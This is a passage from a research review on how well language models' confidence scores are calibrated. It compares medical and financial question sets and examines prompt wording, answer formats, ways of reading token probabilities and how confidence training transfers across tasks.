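People also show this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues trace it to 1977 work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. In 2008, Paul Healy and Don Moore, who also co-wrote the LifeEval study, published experiments in which people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones.

The effect may be at least partly a statistical artefact, a case of regression to the mean. It can appear without any bias when someone has a poor sense of which questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard, with a 50% chance of a right answer, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. Someone who can't tell which are which should state 70% confidence every time, and will be calibrated on the whole test. A researcher who separates the questions will find 20 points of overconfidence on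 the hard half and 20 points of underconfidence on the easy half.

Sorting questions by the person's own results exaggerates the effect. Bad luck lowers accuracy on a group of questions without lowering confidence, so the person tends to look overconfident on the groups with the lowest accuracy.

Michael and colleagues accept regression to the mean as the simplest explanation. LifeEval avoids the sorting problem because the life tables set the difficulty in advance. The prompt also states the margin, which gives a model enough information to infer that a one-year margin is much harder than a 20-year one, but Claude Haiku 3 failed to use that information.

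The cause matters little in practice to a firm that asks only about filings. If filings are the hard half of the test, 70% confidence is 20 points too high on every question the firm asks, even if the model is well calibrated on the whole test.

### Asking for confidence without the answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce overconfidence on hard questions by asking for confidence and answers separately. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, they give the model ten questions and ask it to estimate how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. They then ask for the answers in a separate prompt. They tested three models from 2024 on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level.

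The table compares this method with the ordinary one, in which the model answers a question and states its confidence in the same reply. The models got 87% to 96% of the college biology questions right, but only 31% to 38% of the expert chemistry questions.

| Model | College biology, ordinary ECE | College biology, answer-free ECE | Expert chemistry, ordinary ECE | Expert chemistry, answer-free ECE |
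|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

Answer-free estimation more than halved the error on expert chemistry, but greatly increased it for two of the models on college biology. This would happen if the method mostly lowered confidence on all questions. Xu and colleagues found that only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to difficulty, and it was still less sensitive than people's.

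Part of GPT-4o's improvement came from asking about ten questions at once. When it answered ten questions and estimated its score in the same prompt, its ECE on expert chemistry had already fallen to 0.31. That change made little difference for the other two models, so most of their improvement must have come from separating the confidence from the answer.

Another of the paper's results violates the lower bound on ECE. Xu and colleagues report that, with the answer-free method, GPT-4o had 36% accuracy, 25% average confidence and an ECE of 0.06 on 100 factual questions with open answers. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence, which is 0.11 here, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. The answer-free method probably still improved calibration, since the ordinary method gave 87% confidence at 31% accuracy.

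A clinic or a firm also can't tell from an estimate such as "seven out of ten" which three answers to check, but the estimate could help them decide whether to use the model on a batch of questions.

### Separating difficulty from subject

Researchers could find out how much of a gap between medical and financial questions comes from difficulty by matching the two sets on accuracy. They could either drop the easiest exam questions or keep every question and change the weights, as Yang and colleagues do when comparing models.

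Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions on an exam right, with average confidence of 94% on its right answers and 88% on its wrong ones. It is 3 points overconfident. On filings, its accuracy is 70%. We can reweight the exam answers to match that accuracy by giving each right answer a weight of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and each wrong answer a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3. With these weights, the model is 22 points overconfident on the exam.

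If the model is also 22 points overconfident on the filings, the lower accuracy accounts for the whole difference. If it is 30 points overconfident, about 8 points need another explanation. If it is only 10 points overconfident, the model lowered its confidence because the filings were harder. The calculation assumes that the proportion of right answers changes but the model's confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stays the same.

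Another approach is to group the questions in both sets by difficulty, judged by other models' error rates, and compare the sets within each group. Any of these comparisons should include AUROC as well as ECE because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to every confidence score does not change AUROC.

The method used to control for difficulty can change the result. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models on general-knowledge questions in English and in translations into 16 African languages. The models were about half as accurate in the African languages, and the AUROC of their token probabilities was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. But when he compared questions in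 ten bands of equal English difficulty, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on how he scored difficulty and weighted the bands.

The two results differ because matching on accuracy compares the African languages with only the hardest English questions, where confidence also ranks answers poorly. Matching also reverses the difference in expected calibration error (ECE), which was 0.19 higher in the African languages than on all the English questions but 0.09 lower than on the hardest ones. Comparing within difficulty bands has its own weakness, because questions that were equally difficult in English were still harder for the models in translation.

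Medicine and finance would be harder to compare, because MedQA and FinQA have no questions in common. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean equal knowledge when only one set is multiple choice, because guessing raises the score on that set. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70% on questions with four options but only about 60% on questions that require a number.

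### What medical and financial studies have done

No published study seems to have matched medical and financial questions on accuracy or compared them in bands of equal difficulty. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report ECE and AUROC for both kinds of question, but the grading is too doubtful for a useful comparison.

The nearest medical equivalent of LifeEval is a small pilot, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026). Nazzal wrote 45 invented cases in which a patient had either Alzheimer-type decline or memory problems caused by depression, and varied how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis. He gave each case to GPT-4.1-nano with three versions of the prompt.

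When the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type decline but included conflicting signs, the model was 73% confident and got four of nine answers right. In the conditions where it got every answer right, its confidence was 15 to 29 points too low. This looks like the hard-easy effect within a single medical question, but nine answers from three cases is a very small sample.

The overall expected calibration error (ECE) does not show the model's failure on conflicting cases, because its wrong answers there shared bins with right answers from easier cases. The ECE was 0.151, exactly the difference between the model's accuracy (93.5%) and its average confidence (78.4%), so no bin was overconfident on average.

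*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared medical sets of different difficulty, but measured AUROC, not ECE. Qwen2.5-32B got 72% of MedQA questions right, with an AUROC of 0.78. On MedXpertQA, which has ten-option specialist questions, it got 15% right and the AUROC fell to 0.51.

Lucky guesses explain some of that fall. If the model knew about 5% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 15%, and about two-thirds of its right answers would be luck, which no confidence score can predict. But if it was more confident in the answers it knew than in its guesses, it would still have an AUROC of about 0.68. Difficulty seems to have made the confidence scores less reliable, as well as lowering accuracy.

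The closest evidence for finance comes from economics. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest had little relation to how often they solved them.

### What difficulty leaves unexplained

LifeEval gives a rough idea of how much difficulty could matter. Suppose a model gets 90% right on a medical exam and 70% on questions about financial filings. If overconfidence grew with difficulty as it did on LifeEval, the 20-point difference in accuracy would add about 15 points of overconfidence for an average chat model and about 3 for an average reasoning model. Guessing lifespans is not much like reading filings, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, difficulty could account for most of a large gap in overconfidence in an older chat model,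 and for much less of it in a model that adjusts its confidence well.

Difficulty can't account for differences between models that are equally accurate on the same questions. On 2,503 true-or-false questions in the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86% and 85% right, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.04 and 0.15. When models in the same study rated 1,790 prewritten answers, 52% of which were right, ECE ranged from 0.02 for GPT-o3 to 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was 96% confident on average. Boie and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini were equally accurate on the medical questions in MedMCQA but not equally well calibrated.

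How well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones varies just as much. She and her colleagues had five newer models state their confidence on 200 MedQA questions. Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.6 had similar accuracy (94.5% and 91%), but their AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.46, the latter slightly worse than chance. They made only 11 and 18 errors, so both AUROCs are imprecise, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck.

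## How do the answer format and the way confidence is read change the score?

In an experiment by Kim and Kang, the same answer had an average token probability of about 0.15 after one prompt and 0.73 after another. A difference that large could make a model look badly calibrated on one benchmark and well calibrated on another. The way researchers can read confidence also differs between medical exams and questions about financial filings, because a multiple-choice letter is one token and a numerical answer is usually more than one.

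### Reading confidence from four letters

For a question with four options, a researcher can read the probabilities the model gives the letters A to D just before it writes its answer. These rarely add up to 1, because other tokens, such as "The", get some probability too. Suppose A has 0.54, B 0.18, C 0.06 and D 0.02, which add up to 0.80. Dividing each by 0.80 makes them add up to 1 and gives a confidence in A of 0.675. A researcher who skips this step would report 0.54 for the same answer.

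Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, do this in one step from the model's raw scores $\ell_k$ for the letters:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp(\ell_j)}.$$

The calculation only works if it uses the right tokens. Many models treat "B" and "B" with a space in front as different tokens, and a script can easily read the wrong one. In one test, the probability of the option that Llama-3-8B chose averaged only 0.28, while its stated confidence averaged 97%. An average of 0.28 is barely above the minimum of 0.25, which would mean the model was almost evenly split on nearly every question. That is possible, but a script that read the wrong tokens could produce the same figure.

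Training also affects these probabilities. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. Many of the instruction-trained versions put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, so the score was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's models were an exception.

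If a model reasons before it answers, the letter's probability also depends on the reasoning it has just written. The overall chance that it answers B is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ it might write:

$$P(\text{B}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{B} \mid r).$$

Suppose 70% of these texts lead to B and 30% to C, and the probability of the corresponding letter after each text is 0.99. A researcher who runs the model once will read 0.99 whether the answer is B or C, although the model's overall chance of answering B is only about 0.70. Müller and colleagues found this kind of near-certainty in two families of reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral. The reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out.

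### Reading confidence from a number

A number has the further problem that there are several ways to write it. Suppose the right answer is 15% and the model could write any of these:

| Text | Tokens | Probability | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 15.0% | 4 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 18% (wrong) | 2 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The remaining 0.04 goes to other answers. The model has a 64% chance of giving the right value, but no single spelling of it has a probability above 0.28, and the most likely text is the wrong one. Taking the geometric mean to correct for length gives the least likely spelling the highest score. The scores of the three right spellings then add up to 1.74, so they can't be probabilities.

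Adding up the probabilities of all the texts that mean the same thing would fix this, but nobody can list them all, so researchers sample answers and count them. In 50 answers from this model, we would expect about 14 of "15%", 11 of "0.15", 7 of "15.0%" and 16 of "18%". If researchers count each text separately, 18% wins with a score of 0.32, but if they group the texts by value first, 15% wins with 0.64. Lettered options would need no grouping, because each value has only one letter.

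When the matching rule allows for rounding, the way numbers are grouped can depend on which answer the count starts from. Under a 2% tolerance, 12.3 matches 12.5 and 12.5 matches 12.7, but 12.3 doesn't match 12.7. Wang avoided this problem on FinQA by comparing every repeat with the model's first answer.

Müller and colleagues took the final number from each of ten responses and grouped the responses by that number. Of the four methods they tested on long answers, only agreement between responses gave well-calibrated scores. The calculations were school mathematics and science problems, with no page of a filing to misread, which may explain why agreement was more reliable there than on FinQA, where small models' unanimous answers were often wrong.

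Their multiple-choice results are also hard to compare with other studies because the models labeled each option separately as correct or incorrect, so a model that labeled every option "incorrect" would be right three times out of four.

### Grouping worded answers by meaning

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to answers in words. Its method, Sem-ECE, samples 50 answers to each question and uses another model, GPT-5.4 in the paper's tests, to group those with the same meaning. The largest group supplies the answer, and its share of the 50 is the confidence score. The method then grades the answer and calculates ECE in the usual way.

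There is a small bias in using the same sample to choose the answer and to score it. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers. One of them will usually come out ahead by luck, and the winner's share of 50 answers will average about 0.56, not 0.50. With only eight answers it would average about 0.64. The second version of Sem-ECE removes this inflation by choosing the answer on one half of the sample, $N$, and measuring its share in the other half, $E$:

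$$\hat{z} = \text{the most frequent answer in } N, \qquad \hat{c} = \text{the share of } E \text{ that means } \hat{z}.$$

This version tends to be slightly too low, because the first half sometimes picks an answer other than the model's most likely one. The FinQA scores don't have the inflation either, because the first answer was not one of the eight repeats.

Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on three sets of open questions: SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and PopQA (facts about often obscure people and things). These are the results for two of the models, with the held-out version of Sem-ECE:

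| Model and set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, grouped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SimpleQA | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4, Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4, PopQA | 40% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SimpleQA | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 21% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, PopQA | 51% | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The held-out version had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. Splitting the sample lowered ECE by at most 0.02, so the choice between stated confidence and repeated answers mattered far more than the choice between the two versions. The comparison is a little unfair to stated confidence because the researchers counted any answer with no readable confidence as 100% confident.

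Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with grouped answers on SimpleQA because it repeated the same answer too often. Its most common answer to a question made up 84% of its responses on average, but was right only 48% of the time. No one seems to have run Sem-ECE on medical or financial questions.

### What a list of options adds

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will be right 25% of the time. If it can rule out two of four diagnoses, it will be right half the time by guessing between the other two. When it has to produce a number instead, it has no options to choose from or rule out.

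Answer options can also expose an error. In the invented FinQA question whose answer is 12.5%, a model that divides by the wrong year gets 11.1%. The model can recheck its work if 11.1% isn't among the options, but the mistake will seem correct if someone included that number as a trap. Adding options to FinQA could therefore make confidence scores more or less reliable, depending on which wrong answers people include.

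Models may also prefer a position on the list. A model that picks C whenever it doesn't know the answer will pick C in every repeat and get a self-consistency score of 1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffled the options on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and found that a meaningful share of the agreement came from the letters' positions. To avoid this, researchers can reorder the options before each run and tally answers by the option's text instead of its letter.

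On easier questions, the order of the answer options now seems to have little effect on accuracy. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, shuffled the options of 300 MedQA questions for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.7 percentage points. But a model that gets about 95% of questions right rarely has to guess, so this is weak evidence about what it does when it guesses.

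### When none of the options is right

On an ordinary exam question, a model can't reject every option. Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 MedMCQA questions and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", placed in a random position. The model answered both the original and the altered questions with a letter and a confidence score, and the researchers counted a wrong answer as unsafe if its confidence was above 0.8.

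| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence: original / altered | Unsafe errors: original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% | 81% / 69% | 3% / 19% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 91% / 86% | 18% / 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 90% / 87% | 25% / 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 99% / 100% | 50% / 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% | 91% / 97% | 22% / 83% |

GPT-5 chose one of the wrong options more often than GPT-4o did, but it was less confident when it did so. About 23% of its wrong choices had confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A clinic that accepted only answers above that threshold would therefore have let through fewer than half as many errors with GPT-5. The two small models became more confident when the right answer disappeared. (The figure of 83% for Llama-3-8B seems to include some replies with no readable answer, since the model chose a wrong option on only 80%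 of the questions.)

ECE on the altered questions gives the opposite ranking, 0.60 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's average confidence was only 50 points above its accuracy, so its ECE must also include bins where it was underconfident. Those bins probably contain correct choices of "insufficient information" with low confidence scores. A low score there may mean that the model is unsure of the diagnosis, which is a good reason to abstain, but it counts as poor calibration under ECE.

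The replacement option is also a slightly odd right answer, because the question can still contain enough information to work out the missing one. For example, a question that describes a fracture of the humeral shaft still points to the radial nerve, even if that nerve isn't listed. Afrasyab used a more accurate option, "None of the other answers is correct", and told the models that such an option might appear. On 200 MedMCQA questions, the four newer models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 62% to 81% in the other study. On 300 MedQA questions, they did so 8% to 16% of the time. The newer models, the hint and the wording could each explain some of the improvement. Afrasyab calls these wrong answers "inappropriate-confident", but the models gave only a letter, so the rates don't measure their confidence scores.

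These results mean that someone who lists possible diagnoses and asks a model to choose one can't rely on an exam-based score unless the list is complete. The ordinary calibration figures still apply to exams where one option is always right.

### The same answer after a different prompt

Kim and Kang tested how much the choice of prompt affects comparisons between stated confidence and token probability. They ran each of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four general question sets. Each model gave a short answer and stated its confidence. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts, including the bare question and the full prompt that had produced the answer.

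The average token probability (the geometric mean over the answer's tokens) was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. So stated confidence would usually appear to rank answers better than token probability in a test with the bare question, but worse in a test with the full prompt.

Changing the prompt shifted the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.287 on average, about as much as the difference itself (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, it clearly reversed which method looked better calibrated. Researchers have written a good deal about how to estimate ECE, but in this experiment the choice of estimator had at most about a tenth of the prompt's effect. Replacing ten-bin ECE with any of three other estimators changed the difference by no more than 0.027 on average.

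Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short answer. Without that instruction, a chat model may be set to reply in a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer unlikely even if the sentence would have reached the same conclusion. As with 15% and 0.15, the probability is probably split between different ways of writing the same answer.

Which prompt gave better calibration also depended on how hard the questions were. When a model got more than half of a set right, its token probability was usually better calibrated with the full prompt, because that prompt produced high confidence scores. When it got less than half right, the bare question always gave the lower ECE. So a researcher who used the full prompt on an easy medical set and a hard financial one could find good calibration on the first and bad on the second, and get a different result with the bare question.

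The prompt had less effect on multiple-choice questions. When the models saw lettered options, changing the prompt moved the ECE difference by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, but by 0.15 and 0.34 for Qwen3.5-9B on the two sets tested. This suggests that token-probability figures from medical exams are easier to reproduce than those for free-form numerical answers, but Kim and Kang did not test calculations.

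The models also rated answers supplied to them. They gave a right answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, which was another model's mistake on the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of the pairs, and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. They rated answers of the wrong kind, such as the answer to a different question, at just 18% on average. So stated confidence mostly reflected whether an answer looked suitable, as a value from the wrong row of the right table would.

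Confidence also depended on how a correct answer was written. On trivia questions, the benchmark's main form of the answer got 11 points more confidence than the first alternative it listed. That alternative was also correct, but it got slightly less confidence than a plausible wrong answer.

### Rewording the question about confidence

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much confidence scores change when the prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. The study tested nine models on four sets of factual questions, using ten versions of the instruction to answer and seven versions of the request for confidence. For one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series, stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on how it was requested. The six requests other than the one that produced 0.05 must have averaged about 0.8, so the wide range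 is partly due to one outlier. But a firm normally uses only one prompt, so it wouldn't know if it had picked the one that produced the outlier.

Stated confidence was the most sensitive of the five methods compared, but its test was also the hardest because its seven requests used different scales, including 0 to 10 and phrases such as "Almost certain". Requests for the other methods had only small changes, such as "answer the question" versus "provide an answer to the question". P(True) had the best AUROC, but its score for the same GPT-4o answer still ranged from 0.38 to 1.00.

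Xia and colleagues also tested Platt scaling, which corrects token probabilities with two fitted numbers. Its scores were stable when the prompt changed, but they were also nearly the same for answers with different meanings, so they were little help in deciding which of two answers to trust.

The practical effect of rewording a prompt depends on how many answers it moves across a confidence threshold. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) scored fixed answers with equivalent prompts and found that the choice of prompt alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of them across a threshold of 0.8. For a clinic that handles 1,000 answers, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could change what happens to about 40 to 90 of them.

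Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead added warnings to the original MedMCQA questions, the strongest of which said the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 91% to 90%, and GPT-5's from 81% to 80%. The questions still contained all their original information, and accuracy didn't fall, so a calibrated model had no reason to become less confident, although the researchers treat the small drop as a failure to respond to uncertainty. The warnings did reduce GPT-4o's unsafe errors from 18% to 13%, which probably means many of its scores had been just above the threshold.

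### Which medical and financial figures can be compared?

Within medicine, the closest match is between this study and the one by Boie and colleagues. Both asked for stated confidence on four-option MedMCQA questions. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.119 here and 0.127 there, and GPT-5's was 0.040 and 0.063. (The 0.119 contains a small error, because ECE can't be lower than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.125 for GPT-4o.) The agreement is weaker than the ECEs suggest, because GPT-4o got 78% of the questions right here and 86% there, so its stated confidence was probably several points higher in the study by Boie and colleagues.

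Wang's results for the financial question sets FinQA and TAT-QA can be compared with each other because the models, the eight repeats and the grading rule were the same. No medical result is comparable with them. Testoni and Calixto's medical study also used repeated answers, but with different models and a score based on how varied the answers were.

The token-probability figures aren't directly comparable either. Bentegeac and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o on MedQA, while the best single output signal on FinQA reached only 0.55 to 0.62. The MedQA figure covers all the answers, each of which is a single letter. The FinQA figure covers only the answers on which small models were unanimous, which leaves out most of the errors that are easy to detect.

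The closest to a fair comparison across subjects uses GPT-5's stated confidence when it chooses from a fixed list. Its ECE was 0.04 to 0.06 on MedMCQA and 0.14 to 0.20 on sentences from Federal Reserve meetings. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the prompts and difficulty weren't matched, and classifying a sentence requires no arithmetic. For calculations on filings, only Khanmohammadi and colleagues have used the same methods on both medical and financial questions, and the problems with their grading still apply.

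## Does confidence mean the same for a recalled fact as for a calculated answer?

Confidence probably doesn't mean the same for both, because a score seems to rest on different evidence when a model recalls a fact than when it calculates an answer. Training that improves one kind of score often improves the other less. But one experiment suggests that this depends more on how familiar the questions are than on the kind of task. The detailed figures come mostly from trivia, mathematics and puzzles, not company filings.

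### Recalling, finding and calculating

The hypothesis is that a confidence score of 0.9 reflects something different when a model recalls, copies or calculates an answer, so answers scored 0.9 could be right about 90% of the time for one task and much less often for another. When a model recalls which nerve is most often injured in a fracture of the humeral shaft, its confidence can rest only on how strongly one answer stands out from the others. When it copies the 2019 revenue from licence fees out of a table, its confidence depends on whether another row or year looks just as suitable. When it calculates how fast operating expenses grew, it can also check its own written steps.

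There is some direct evidence that written reasoning contributes to a model's confidence score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the internals of Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and found that information about its confidence was spread through its written reasoning, especially near the end. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), a second model given only the written reasoning could reconstruct very similar confidence scores. A model that recalls a fact in one step produces no such text.

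A question's subject doesn't determine what kind of task it is. Most FinQA questions require both finding figures and calculating with them, and Wang's selection and computation errors roughly correspond to failures in these two steps. A MedQA case may require reasoning from symptoms to a disease and then recalling how the disease works. A difference in calibration between medicine and finance is therefore a difference between two mixtures of tasks.

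### Does training on one kind of task help with another?

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the strongest claim that confidence comes in separate kinds. It trained models to give better confidence scores and found two families of tasks, one centred on reasoning and the other on retrieving and copying information. The benefits of training on one task carried over to others in the same family, but the training made both calibration and accuracy worse on tasks in the other family.

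The paper's remedy is to split confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence lies. With this split, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked across both families. A question about a filing shows why the split could help. Leaving aside lucky mistakes,

$$P(\text{right answer}) = P(\text{right figures}) \times P(\text{right calculation} \mid \text{right figures}).$$

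If a model assigns 70% confidence to its choice of table row and 98% to the subtraction, its confidence in the answer should be about 69%. An analyst who sees the two separate scores, and not just the 69%, will know to check the row. Separate scores suit FinQA better than MedMCQA, because a question that requires only recall gives the model no evidence to search.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured transfer from one kind of reasoning question to another in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. They had two small models answer each question in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ten times. The share of right answers became the confidence the model should state for that question. They then trained the models only on these confidence scores, not on the reasoning or the answers.

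For Llama-3.2-3B, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06 on new GSM8K questions and from 0.47 to 0.18 on MATH-500, a harder mathematics set that it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41% to 57%. The model also began to check its work, most often when its confidence was low. About 20% of its GSM8K responses included a check, up from less than 1.5%.

Part of the improvement in ECE may have little to do with self-knowledge. When Jang and colleagues trained the same model on random confidence scores, its ECE on GSM8K still fell to about 0.11, roughly half its value before training. AUROC is a better guide because it measures only whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.50 to 0.63 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 0.599 to 0.603 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose ECE had fallen by a third. The Qwen model seems to have learned to give lower confidence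 scores overall without getting much better at assigning lower confidence to its wrong answers.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested whether training a model to state its confidence on calculation questions carries over to recall questions, and the reverse. They trained GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions with short answers), or on those two and MMLU-Pro combined. Accuracy was low because the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence score with no working, and because the test questions were harder than the full sets.

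| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, before / after | ECE, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 21% / 21% | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 21% / 6% | 0.75 / 0.38 | 0.53 / 0.63 |
| All three | GSM8K | 21% / 20% | 0.75 / 0.06 | 0.53 / 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 49% / 50% | 0.41 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 49% / 51% | 0.41 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.71 |
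| All three | TriviaQA | 49% / 48% | 0.42 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.86 |

Training on trivia cut arithmetic accuracy from 21% to 6%. But ECE still improved in both directions, and Llama-3.1-70B, the other model in the study, lost only about three points of accuracy on GSM8K after training on trivia. These results support only part of the claim in *Confidence is Not Universal*, but they don't contradict the rest, because TriviaQA tests memory here, not finding and copying text from a document.

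Training on all three sets together, with a single confidence score and no split, worked about as well as training on each one separately. It also lowered ECE on MetaMedQA, a set of clinical cases the models hadn't trained on, from 0.23 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.27 to 0.09 for Llama-3.1-70B. Mixed training may be enough for medical questions that combine recall and reasoning. It's unclear whether it would be enough for filings, since none of the three training sets requires finding a figure in a table.

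*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on worked reasoning improved their calibration on reasoning tasks but could harm it on questions that depend on precise facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, partly reversed the harm.

### Is it the task or the distance from the training questions?

Transfer might also be poor because a model learns how often it is right on familiar questions and falls back on a cruder signal elsewhere, whatever the task. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* by training each of ten small models to predict, before answering, the probability that it would give the right option. The questions came from MedMCQA, MMLU-Pro and a large set of multiple-choice arithmetic problems, and the test topics always differed from the training topics.

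The cruder signal is how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. Yax and colleagues measured it as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The concentration is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong.

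After training on MedMCQA, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with how concentrated its answers were on one option (0.94) than with the probability of the right option (0.81). It greatly overestimated its chance of being right on questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option. After training on arithmetic, its confidence on new arithmetic problems followed the probability of the right option almost perfectly (0.99).

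The rest of the experiment suggests that this difference probably comes from how far the test questions were from the training set, rather than from recall versus calculation. Confidence also followed concentration on arithmetic when models were trained on medicine or MMLU-Pro, and on medicine when they were trained on arithmetic. The arithmetic test problems were much closer to the arithmetic training problems than ophthalmology, for example, is to other medical topics. Across individual questions, confidence tended to follow concentration more when the question was farther from the training set (a correlation of 0.49).

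For models of this size, familiarity seems to explain more than the kind of task does. But the models answered without writing out any working, so the experiment doesn't test whether written steps set calculation apart. Kumaran (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In that study, models answered a question, stated their confidence and then decided whether to give the answer to a user. Their stated confidence followed that decision more closely than it followed whether the answer was right.

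### Half-remembered facts

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, another ICML 2026 paper, found that models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence. It compared models after shrinking them, damaging part of their memory, cutting their reasoning short or storing their parameters less precisely, and also tested models that were given the evidence. Models were much more overconfident when their memory was partial or outdated than when they had no relevant knowledge or reasoned from supplied evidence.

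Confidence in recalled facts can be reliable on one question set and much less so on another. *BAS* (2026) found that large models had an ECE near zero on MedQA but struggled to express uncertainty when they lacked a specific fact. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) found a similar contrast when it tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 TriviaQA questions and on 201 questions that native Marathi speakers wrote from regional news in India. Claude's ECE after answering was 0.08 on the trivia and 0.26 on the regional questions, while GPT-5.4's was 0.19 and 0.29. Translating the trivia into Marathi had much less effect, so the language was not the main problem. Kale cautions that the regional questions also differ from the trivia in other ways.

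If overconfidence is worst when a model partly remembers a fact, the model should be more overconfident about a half-remembered drug interaction than about an equally hard question about a page it can read. No one seems to have made that comparison with MedMCQA and FinQA. Giving a model the evidence is not enough by itself, since Wang's small models had the right page and still repeated the same wrong answer on many questions.

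### Do models know their own limits at all?

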